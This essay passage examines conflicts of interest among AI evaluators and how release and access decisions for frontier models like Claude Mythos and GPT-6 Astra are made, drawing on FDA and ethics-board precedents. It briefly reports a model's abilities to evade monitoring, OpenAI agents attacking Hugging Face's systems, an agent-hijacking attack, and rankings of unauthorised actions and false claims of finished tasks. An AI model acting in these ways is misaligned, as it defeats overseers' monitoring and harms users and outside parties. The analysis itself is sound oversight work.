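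METR's November assessment is also hard to explain as a favour to Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

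A finding that AI is powerful also helps Anthropic, though, because it supports Amodei's argument for slowing the whole industry down and may persuade investors that the company's products are valuable. METR would show its independence more clearly by publishing something that only made Anthropic look bad, such as evidence that managers had ignored one of the company's safety rules. Even then, outsiders would know only about the cases METR reported.

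### What the written policies cover

METR promises on its website to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any remaining ones in the assessments they affect. This is better than one general statement because readers can see which tie might matter to each finding. The website's summary has a clear rule about donations but doesn't mention limits on staff shares, recusal (stepping aside from a particular assessment) or cooling-off periods, and it refers readers to a longer policy for details.

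A disclosure also has to be specific. Readers learn almost nothing from "Some staff have social ties." It would be more useful to say, for example, that two of a report's six authors used to work for the developer, none owns shares in it, and one has a close friend there who had no part in the work under review. The disclosure doesn't need to name the friend.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets the developer screen Transluce's team for conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI approves individual team members in many of its assessments. A developer has good reason to reject someone who might pass secrets to a competitor. It has much less reason to reject someone who owns its shares or hopes to work for it. Those ties should worry readers most, so someone other than the developer should check for them.

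OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for its programme. The value of a cooling-off period depends on which moves it prevents. Barring assessors from joining a competitor for a year would protect OpenAI's secrets. To protect readers from an assessor who hopes for a job at OpenAI, the period would have to cover moves to OpenAI itself. Neither rule would help with an assessor who recently left OpenAI, because both apply only to future jobs.

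Other evaluators have started to write rules too. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a conflict-of-interest policy and says the evaluation field should model itself on larger, established industries. The field could borrow a rule from credit ratings. When an analyst joins a company she rated within the past year, American law requires the rating agency to review her work on that company and correct the rating if necessary. An AI evaluator could do the same when an employee leaves for a developer she assessed. This would make it riskier to write a lenient report in the hope of a job, without stopping anyone from changing employers.

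### Whether a ban on shares would leave too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues argue that excluding every expert who owns shares would leave too few auditors. Their concern is reasonable, because many of the people who understand frontier models best learned about them at a developer. Replacing them with outsiders who have little access could make audits worse, as in the earlier illustration.

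But a shareholder can sell her shares. If the illustration's expert with a stake sold hers and became as candid as the independent expert, her audit quality would rise from 40% to 76%. A ban can also cover only the people who assess a particular company and their supervisors. METR has six employees inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI. Even if six developers each admitted a dozen evaluators, the field would need only 72 people without shares in the company they assess. Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators include owning no shares in it. If it applies that condition to each person, it has already found six who meet it.

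Employees and former employees of a private company can often sell their shares only when the company allows it, so a developer could control an evaluator's personal finances as well as her access. The developer should agree to let evaluators sell their shares before they start work. Tax is another obstacle, since someone who joined a developer early may owe a great deal when she sells. The United States lets many federal officials postpone this tax if they have to sell investments to avoid a conflict of interest, and Congress could offer auditors the same terms.

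An expert who can't or won't sell her shares can recuse herself instead. This works well for a researcher with shares in one developer, who can assess another, as long as readers know that she might gain from a bad report on a competitor. It works less well for an evaluator's chief executive, who decides on budgets, promotions and what to publish. She would have to hand over all such decisions that affected the company, and her staff would still know that she owned the shares.

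A mixed team is a reasonable compromise when nobody else has the necessary knowledge. Suppose the expert with a stake finds 80% of serious faults and speaks up about half of them, as before. A colleague without shares reads the same records and, when the expert stays silent about a fault she has found, notices and reports it 60% of the time. The team then reports:

0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.64

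That is much better than 40%, though still below the independent expert's 76%. If one model in five has a serious fault, the chance that a model with a clean report has one falls from about 13% to 8%. These numbers are again illustrative, and they assume the colleague sees the original records. If she sees only what the expert passes on, she adds very little. The team should also have someone without shares choose the tests and write the conclusions, while the expert explains how the systems work.

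Evaluators can't give up friendships as easily as they can sell shares, and a rule against knowing anyone at a developer would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. They can still recuse themselves from reviewing a close friend's work. They could also add reviewers from outside the AI safety community, such as accident investigators or statisticians, who may need help with the technical details but have no former colleagues at the developer to protect.

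## Evaluators who gain from a model's release

An individual evaluator can remove a conflict of interest by selling her shares or letting a colleague evaluate a friend's work. A company that sells, uses or competes with an AI model can't do this so easily, because its interest is part of its business. The company is a beneficiary if it gains money, business or advantage from the model's release or from early access to it, though a competitor may gain from a delay.

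Changing who pays for an evaluation doesn't remove this conflict. If a central fund, rather than the developer, paid the fee, a consulting firm would still earn money from installing the model for its other clients, and a bank would still want the model before other banks got it.

### Which way each stake pushes

| Evaluator | What it gains from | Verdict it may lean towards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | A model that works and doesn't harm it | Strict about faults that affect it, less interested in harm to others |
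| Customer with early access | Using the model before its competitors | Safe enough for us, but not yet for everyone |
| Reseller or installer | Each sale | Safe to release widely and soon |
| Investor | A rise in the developer's value | Safe and impressive |
| Supplier | The developer's continued spending | Whatever keeps the developer buying |
| Competitor | A rival's delay or bad reputation | Unsafe, or lenient if the rival will test its models in return |
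| Government buyer | Powerful tools for its own agencies | Early access and fewer restrictions for itself |

One company can have several of these stakes. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023, and Google followed with $2 billion, according to *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*. Both sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and both had early access to its most capable model in 2026. Google also develops Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's success helps Google as an investor but hurts it as a competitor, and outsiders can't easily tell which matters more, so a useful disclosure would list every stake.

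### Early use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It thought the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It let selected organisations use the model first, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

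Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, an average of about $2 million for each of the roughly 50 initial participants. After that, it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Participants could buy access to the model from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so these three launch partners were also resellers.

Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, had another reason to want early access. In March, shares of security firms, including both of them, fell sharply on a report that Anthropic was testing the model, according to ARY News' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026). If investors fear that a model will replace a security firm's products, the firm has a strong reason to be among the few that can use it.

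Most partners reported finding hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws each in their software within a month, and more than ten thousand in total, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

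Anthropic chose which of these results to publish, and the partners had received a valuable product free. But a software flaw is good evidence even when an interested party reports it, because someone else can reproduce it. Anthropic arranged such a check for flaws that the model had found in open-source software. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) had been rated correctly.

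The model had counted 6,202 serious flaws in open-source projects. At the reviewers' rate, the true number would be nearly 3,900, assuming the flaws they examined were typical of the rest. The firms did not check the ten thousand flaws in the partners' own software.

The partners' commercial ties to Anthropic are well documented, but there is no evidence that any partner exaggerated. The larger problem is that even accurate reports don't show whether a wider release would be safe. A partner can show that the model finds flaws in the partner's own software without knowing whether attackers could get around the safeguards on a public version. Reports of a dangerous ability are a reason for caution, but they also help to sell the model. XBOW, a security company, credited it with "absolutely unprecedented precision".

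### Evaluators with other business in AI

Accenture both evaluates Anthropic and earns money from spreading its products. In December 2025, Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. In their press release, Accenture and Anthropic promised an investment to "drive Claude adoption at scale". Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI a week earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025).

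When Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator in September 2026, each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the announcement. They wanted evaluators to meet three minimum conditions: no ownership or control by frontier AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no reward that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition.

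Installing a model for clients may matter more to an evaluation firm than the evaluation fee. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year from evaluating a model and $100 million from installing it. If a critical report led one client in ten to cancel, the firm would lose as much as if the developer had ended the evaluation contract. Separating the evaluators from the sales staff would limit what each group knows about the other's work, but the parent company would still lose the money.

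Anthropic argues that Accenture is suited to the role because it helps businesses and governments use AI in many industries and so understands how they use it in practice. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that Accenture will also evaluate other developers. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, since it could steer clients towards a competitor's model if Claude had a serious fault. Accenture would find it harder to report a fault that affected every leading model, because that could hurt its whole AI business.

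Reuters reported in October that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage. Accenture's conflict is clear, but there isn't yet a record of findings to show whether the conflict distorts its conclusions. An evaluator without that conflict could check by repeating a random sample of Accenture's tests and comparing the conclusions.

In the same month, Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face, which Nvidia had agreed to buy. The Next Web (2026) reported the price as $12.93 billion in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train and run their models, so it gains when those developers grow quickly. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been optimistic about the pace of development and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

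Hugging Face also has reasons to be strict with Anthropic. It hosts models that people can download instead of paying for Claude, and OpenAI's agents attacked its systems in July, so it knows how an uncontrolled AI system can harm an outsider. It isn't clear which of its interests would influence an evaluation most. Hugging Face is still only a proposed evaluator, so there is no evaluation to judge yet, and Nvidia, its future owner, has a stake in the whole industry. An agreement with Hugging Face should at least let it publish a finding without Nvidia's approval.

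Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, is closer to a supplier than to an auditor. It helps debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish what it learns, according to ITPro. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, but is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

This may make the models safer, but if Goodfire later certified a training run it had helped to fix, it would be judging its own work. American accounting rules ban auditors from keeping a client's books for a similar reason. Nobody has shown that Goodfire has distorted a finding. The simplest safeguard is to describe its work as technical help and have someone else assess the result.

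Scale AI shows how quickly an evaluator's interests can change. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute selected it as the first outside company authorised to test models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale mainly supplied training data to AI companies. Its research arm would develop tests with the institute, and Scale AI said developers could choose whether to take them and whether to share the results with the government.

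A data supplier that evaluates its customers' models has a reason not to embarrass them. It can also favour them unintentionally. If the same experts write mathematics problems for a customer's training and for a public test, that customer's model may do better because it has learned their style. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) includes Scale among the private evaluators, which keep some or all of their testing methods secret. Keeping test questions private stops models from learning the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions resemble a customer's training data in this way.

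In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Meta is one of the developers that Scale might test, and it had only a small investment in Scale when the institute selected the company. There is no public evidence that Scale's tests favoured Meta or any other customer. Still, a government that appoints an evaluator should require it to report changes of ownership, and should be able to suspend the appointment while it reviews them.

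### When a developer pays for the test

Developers also pay for benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models. In July 2024, Anthropic started a programme to pay outside organisations for new ones, including tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks. It later supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test how well a model can exploit software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored highest on both, and Anthropic disclosed its support in the same update that reported the results. The top scores alone don't suggest the tests were unfair, since the model was also unusually good at finding real flaws.

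OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was more troubling because it came with access to the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, published the benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 and kept most of the problems secret so that developers couldn't train models on them. The best models at the time solved less than 2%. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until around the time of that announcement.

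In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that a contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership earlier. He accepted that Epoch should have insisted on the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the partnership. Some might have refused to contribute if they had known that one developer would see their work.

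Epoch kept back the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could check OpenAI's results. If a model had learned the other answers, it should do worse on these. Such a small set can reveal only a large difference, however. A model that honestly solves 25% of problems would score anywhere from about 13% to 37% on 50 of them in 95% of cases. The calculation uses the standard error of a proportion:

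√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.06

The range extends about two standard errors in each direction.

Epoch tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's December score looks suspicious but could have innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used more computing power and a better set-up, the two organisations used different sets of problems, and the released model was not the version OpenAI had tested. Epoch clearly had a conflict of interest and handled it badly, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the answers or that its original score was false.

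### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of a distorted result comes from Chatbot Arena, the ranking run by LMArena (now Arena). A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent, much as chess ratings do.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories in that period.

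Choosing the best of several scores raises the expected score even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error of s, the expected gain is:

expected gain = s × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. On that basis, luck alone would raise a developer's best score by about 6 points with two identical copies, 17 points with ten and 22 points with 27.

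Developers usually test versions that differ, so they can gain more. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing, but their figures are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from ten versions would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points.

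A technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation depends entirely on how much variation its designers assumed. It reports that 50 identical submissions received nearly the same scores, and puts the effect at about a tenth of the size claimed. Both this result and that of the experiment with two copies can be true, because luck matters less as the number of votes increases. Arena also says that new votes after a release quickly remove the bias. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until the model received another 2,000 votes.

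Fresh votes correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of trying many versions. According to The Decoder, Arena's operators defended that advantage, arguing that it is good if testing helps developers build models that millions of people prefer. The programmer Simon Willison replied that letting developers pick the best of dozens of versions and hide the other scores encourages them to game the ranking. The winning version may really be more popular with Arena's users, but a developer that can enter only once has no chance to search for such a version.

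Popularity on Arena also differs from general ability. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test similar to Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

This happened with Llama 4. Meta entered a version optimised for human preference, and Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version entered the ranking in second place, while the version people could download came 32nd when Arena later tested it, so the original ranking would have badly misled anyone who used it to choose the public model.

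Arena's sales to developers can't have caused this distortion, because Arena launched its first paid product five months later, in September 2025. But Arena depended on developers for their newest models, which may have made it reluctant to impose strict rules on them. Singh and colleagues disclosed an interest of their own, since several worked for Cohere, a smaller developer whose models Arena ranks. Readers can check their identical-copy experiment and their count of private versions more easily than their motives.

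Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. Arena will remove a model from the ranking if the two differ. This rule would have covered Llama 4's special version, but it doesn't require developers to publish the scores of versions they reject.

Arena's commercial stake has also grown. Its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, and it has since raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. It now ranks models on alignment too, including how often they take unauthorised actions or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models lead the preliminary ranking. There is no evidence that Arena favoured them, but ranking customers on safety needs stricter rules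 than ranking which answers people like.

### Competitors and governments

Competitors don't always exaggerate each other's faults. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from their own safety tests of each other's models. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini aligned as well as its own models or better, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic also found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially a willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models followed the instruction hierarchy well but were weaker at resisting attempts to break their safeguards.

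A competitor's praise is fairly credible because it goes against the competitor's interest, although each company might have hoped for favorable treatment in return. Little was at stake in this exercise because the companies tested models that were already public, and both could point out that their newest models had improved. A competitor might behave differently if its report could delay a rival's launch by three months.

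Governments can be good at finding defects. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. When the center combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, the attack succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. This account comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), and OpenAI had little reason to invent a flaw in its own product.

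But governments also buy the models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5.2 to approved US public-sector security teams for cyber defence (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). A government that wants powerful cyber tools for its own agencies may favour giving those agencies early access and tightly limiting everyone else's.

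A government buyer may see a safeguard as a defect. According to Happy Mag's *Anthropic locks down its most powerful AI yet with Project Glasswing*, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use, particularly for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The dispute was over terms of use and doesn't show that a government safety test was biased, but it does show why the agency that tests a model should not answer to the department that wants to buy it. The American testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, which gives it some distance from military buyers, though the Commerce and Defense Departments both answer to the president.

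### What interested evaluators can do well

Excluding everyone who benefits from a model from evaluating it would lose a lot of useful knowledge. A bank knows which of its systems a criminal would attack, and a software company can tell whether a reported flaw is real. A consulting firm sees mistakes that occur only when thousands of employees use a model for ordinary work. These organisations also have reason to care about faults, because they would bear some of the damage.

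Evaluators bear only part of the harm a release causes, however. Suppose a release would cause $100 million in expected harm, including $5 million to the evaluator, and would earn the evaluator $10 million. The evaluator would gain $5 million overall by supporting the release, while other people would bear $95 million in expected harm. Its own possible losses make it more careful, but not careful enough to represent everyone else's interests.

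The best test of what an interested evaluator should do is how easily someone without the same interest can check its work:

| Task | Suitable for an interested evaluator? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Report a defect | Yes | Someone else can reproduce it |
| Describe how people use the model | Yes | It discloses its stake, and other users report too |
| Measure an ability | With safeguards | Another evaluator holds unseen questions and repeats some tests |
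| Rank competing models | With safeguards | All developers follow the same rules and publish every score |
| Certify that a risk is low | No | It can supply evidence to an independent judge |
| Decide who gets access | No | It can describe its needs and exposure |

Unlike finding defects, certification relies on judgement and on the absence of bad results. If Cloudflare reports a bug, its engineers can confirm it. If a reseller reports that it found no serious danger, readers need to know how hard it looked and which explanations it accepted. The experiments with forensic experts found more bias on the more subjective scale, so a stake in a model's release is likely to do the most damage in certification.

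Access decisions create a further problem, because early users' interests change once they have fixed their own systems. By 22 May, developers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them. At that point, a large company with its own security team could honestly say it was ready for a wider release, even though a hospital that relied on the unpatched software was not. The company might also prefer a delay, to keep its advantage over competitors. In either case, its view would reflect its own situation and be poor evidence about the hospital's.

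Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. But Anthropic itself still ran the access programme it expanded in October 2026, which had three tiers that security professionals could apply to. An independent body could decide on those applications and still ask the early users what they had found.

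## Who takes part in release and access decisions

If an independent body decided who could use a model like Claude Mythos, the choice of members would depend on what each would do, because a release decision involves four roles. Some people supply evidence, for example by testing the model or describing how they use it. Others check that evidence by repeating tests or reading the developer's records. Advisers weigh it and recommend what to do. Someone then decides whether to release the model, to whom, in what order and with which safeguards.

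A reader who sees a long list of outside testers in a system card may think the testers approved the release, when they only sent the developer their results.

### GPT-6 Astra from test to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's safety policy. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing. It concluded on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and released the model two days later.

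OpenAI produced much of the evidence itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but may have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from more recent flaws, on which Astra far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some of the normal protections, and after another 12 hours against the official one.

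The security firm Irregular ran its own tests. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's results alone would have made a weaker case for the Critical label than OpenAI's did. OpenAI reached the stricter conclusion even though it had delayed parts of the release to add safeguards. The label also shows customers that the model is powerful, so it partly benefited OpenAI.

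Other testers had little time. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days and got four. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute couldn't finish testing how well people could monitor Astra during long tasks, so it drew no overall conclusion about that. Four private firms looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

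These firms and SecureBio checked whether the safeguards worked. It is less clear whether any outsider checked OpenAI's own tests, such as the attack on the browser. OpenAI did report the flaws to the software's makers, who can confirm that the flaws are real. The US government also reviewed Astra before release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Sam Altman called the review voluntary and productive, and that officials can have access to a model for up to 30 days. The White House hasn't published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether officials only tested Astra or also advised on its release.

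OpenAI handled both the advice and the decision on Astra's release internally. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. For Astra, the group drew on an internal report with details that OpenAI considered unsafe to publish. Leadership then concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

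At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The company made the committee independent of management in 2024, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The committee can delay a release, and a 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general confirmed that it can halt one. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which owned about a quarter of the company after the company's 2025 restructuring. Even if the committee's members own no shares, a long delay could reduce the foundation's wealth. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees own no shares can elect a majority of the company's board.

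| Role | Who held it for Astra |
|---|---|
| Supplying evidence | OpenAI, Irregular, SecureBio, Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Checking it | SecureBio and four private firms, for the safeguards; possibly US officials |
| Advising | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Deciding | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee |

Outsiders had some influence on the standards. OpenAI surveyed 14 external experts before setting the scores that would cause concern on three new biology tests, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. Specialists are the right people to say what a score means in a laboratory, but a threshold also reflects how much risk is acceptable, and expertise in virology doesn't give someone a better claim to decide that than the people who would bear the risk.

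### Who gets the stronger version

OpenAI also had to decide who could use Astra's full hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving access first to a small group of testers, then to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access.

In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack for a known flaw, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Defenders use such attacks to find out which flaws matter most, but criminals could use them to break in. An applicant that OpenAI rejects therefore goes without a valuable tool that a competitor may have.

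Extra checks also affect people who never asked for hacking tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), if OpenAI's monitoring flags an action, a ChatGPT user may be able to review it and continue, but a task running through the developer interface stops. A small business whose automated work keeps stopping has useful evidence about the safeguards but takes no part in deciding how strict they should be.

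### When a government decides

In June 2026, the US government took over part of the access decision for an earlier model, GPT-5.6. The White House asked OpenAI to release it at first only to a few partners the government had approved. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reports that Altman told staff officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed, but said the process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to say this, but its point about defenders is fair.

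OpenAI and Anthropic didn't know whose approval they needed. OpenAI had discussed a phased release with two White House offices and told senior officials its plans. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then warned the company not to go ahead without approval from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Anthropic had worked with the government to find flaws in its Fable model, and officials reportedly raised no objection to the planned release. After the launch, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model.

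Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told Gold that this approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He still thought governments should be able to recall dangerous models. Elected governments have a better claim than a company to decide how much risk the public should bear, but people can hold them to account only if they publish their criteria and give reasons for their decisions.

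Government testing institutes have a narrower job than the officials who approved GPT-5.6's customers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. For earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave Britain's institute unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. This was unusually good access for checking evidence. An institute that also approved releases might find it harder to admit later that it had missed something.

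### Three precedents from medicine

American drug regulation separates the four roles more clearly. A drug company supplies the evidence, and scientists at the FDA check it. For difficult cases, the FDA asks an advisory committee of outside experts, mostly doctors and statisticians, to discuss the drug in public and vote. The FDA then decides whether to approve the drug.

Drug advisory committees usually include a voting consumer representative and a nonvoting industry representative. The consumer representative needs enough technical knowledge to follow the evidence. The industry representative speaks for drug companies in general, not for the company whose drug is under review. Members of the public can also speak at a hearing. An AI committee could likewise hear what early-access partners know about the model without letting them vote on who gets access next.

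The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that it disagreed with about 22% of committee recommendations between 2008 and 2015, usually by being stricter. The best-known case where it was more lenient is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. In 2020, ten committee members voted that the drug's one positive trial was not enough evidence that it worked, one was uncertain, and none voted in favour. The FDA approved the drug the next year, and three members resigned. The committee's public vote made the approval much easier for others to challenge.

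Ethics boards have more power. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. The board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest can't take part in the review except to answer questions. The institution can't overrule the board's rejection of a study, though it can still reject a study the board has approved.

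A veto can still be weak if the researcher chooses who holds it. In 2009, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, sent private review boards a proposal to test a made-up surgical gel. Two boards rejected it, but a third, Coast IRB, approved it. These boards charge for reviews, so a company that chooses among them has the same power as one that chooses its auditor. Having one outside member on a board doesn't guarantee that person influence, since the board can meet without them as long as a non-scientist is present.

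In a blinded trial, patients and doctors can't see whether one group is doing worse. A small independent monitoring board looks at the unblinded results at planned intervals during the trial, often using a stopping rule it agreed on in advance. It can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

In December 2006, a monitoring board recommended that Pfizer stop a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug, in about 15,000 patients. By then, 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the equally large comparison group. If the drug made no difference, we would expect 66.5 deaths in each group, with a standard deviation of about √(133 × 0.25) ≈ 5.8. The result was about 2.7 standard deviations from an even split, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Pfizer immediately stopped the trial and abandoned the drug, after reportedly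 spending about $800 million on it.

A similar board would suit the staged release of an AI model. It could review confidential incident reports against limits the developer set before launch. The developer might agree, for instance, not to admit the next group of users if Astra took more than a certain number of unauthorised actions. Choosing the limit would be harder than in medicine, because there is no comparison group and one serious incident could matter more than a hundred minor ones.

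### Whether financial ties change votes

Drug advisory committees also offer direct evidence on how conflicts affect advice. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict of interest, and only 1% of committee members stepped aside. Some kinds of conflict were weakly associated with how people voted. Excluding the votes of everyone who had disclosed a conflict would have made most results less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed any of them.

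Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members from 1997 to 2011. A typical member had about a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was 63% for members with a financial tie only to that company, and 84% for members who served on advisory boards only for that company. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

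The two results are consistent. Suppose three of a committee's twelve members have ties only to the drug's maker, and each is 11 percentage points more likely to support the drug. On average, their ties add 3 × 0.11 = 0.33 votes. That would rarely change the outcome, although it could in a close vote or on a smaller committee. If the three members instead sat on the company's advisory boards, and each was 32 percentage points more likely to support the drug, their ties would add almost one vote.

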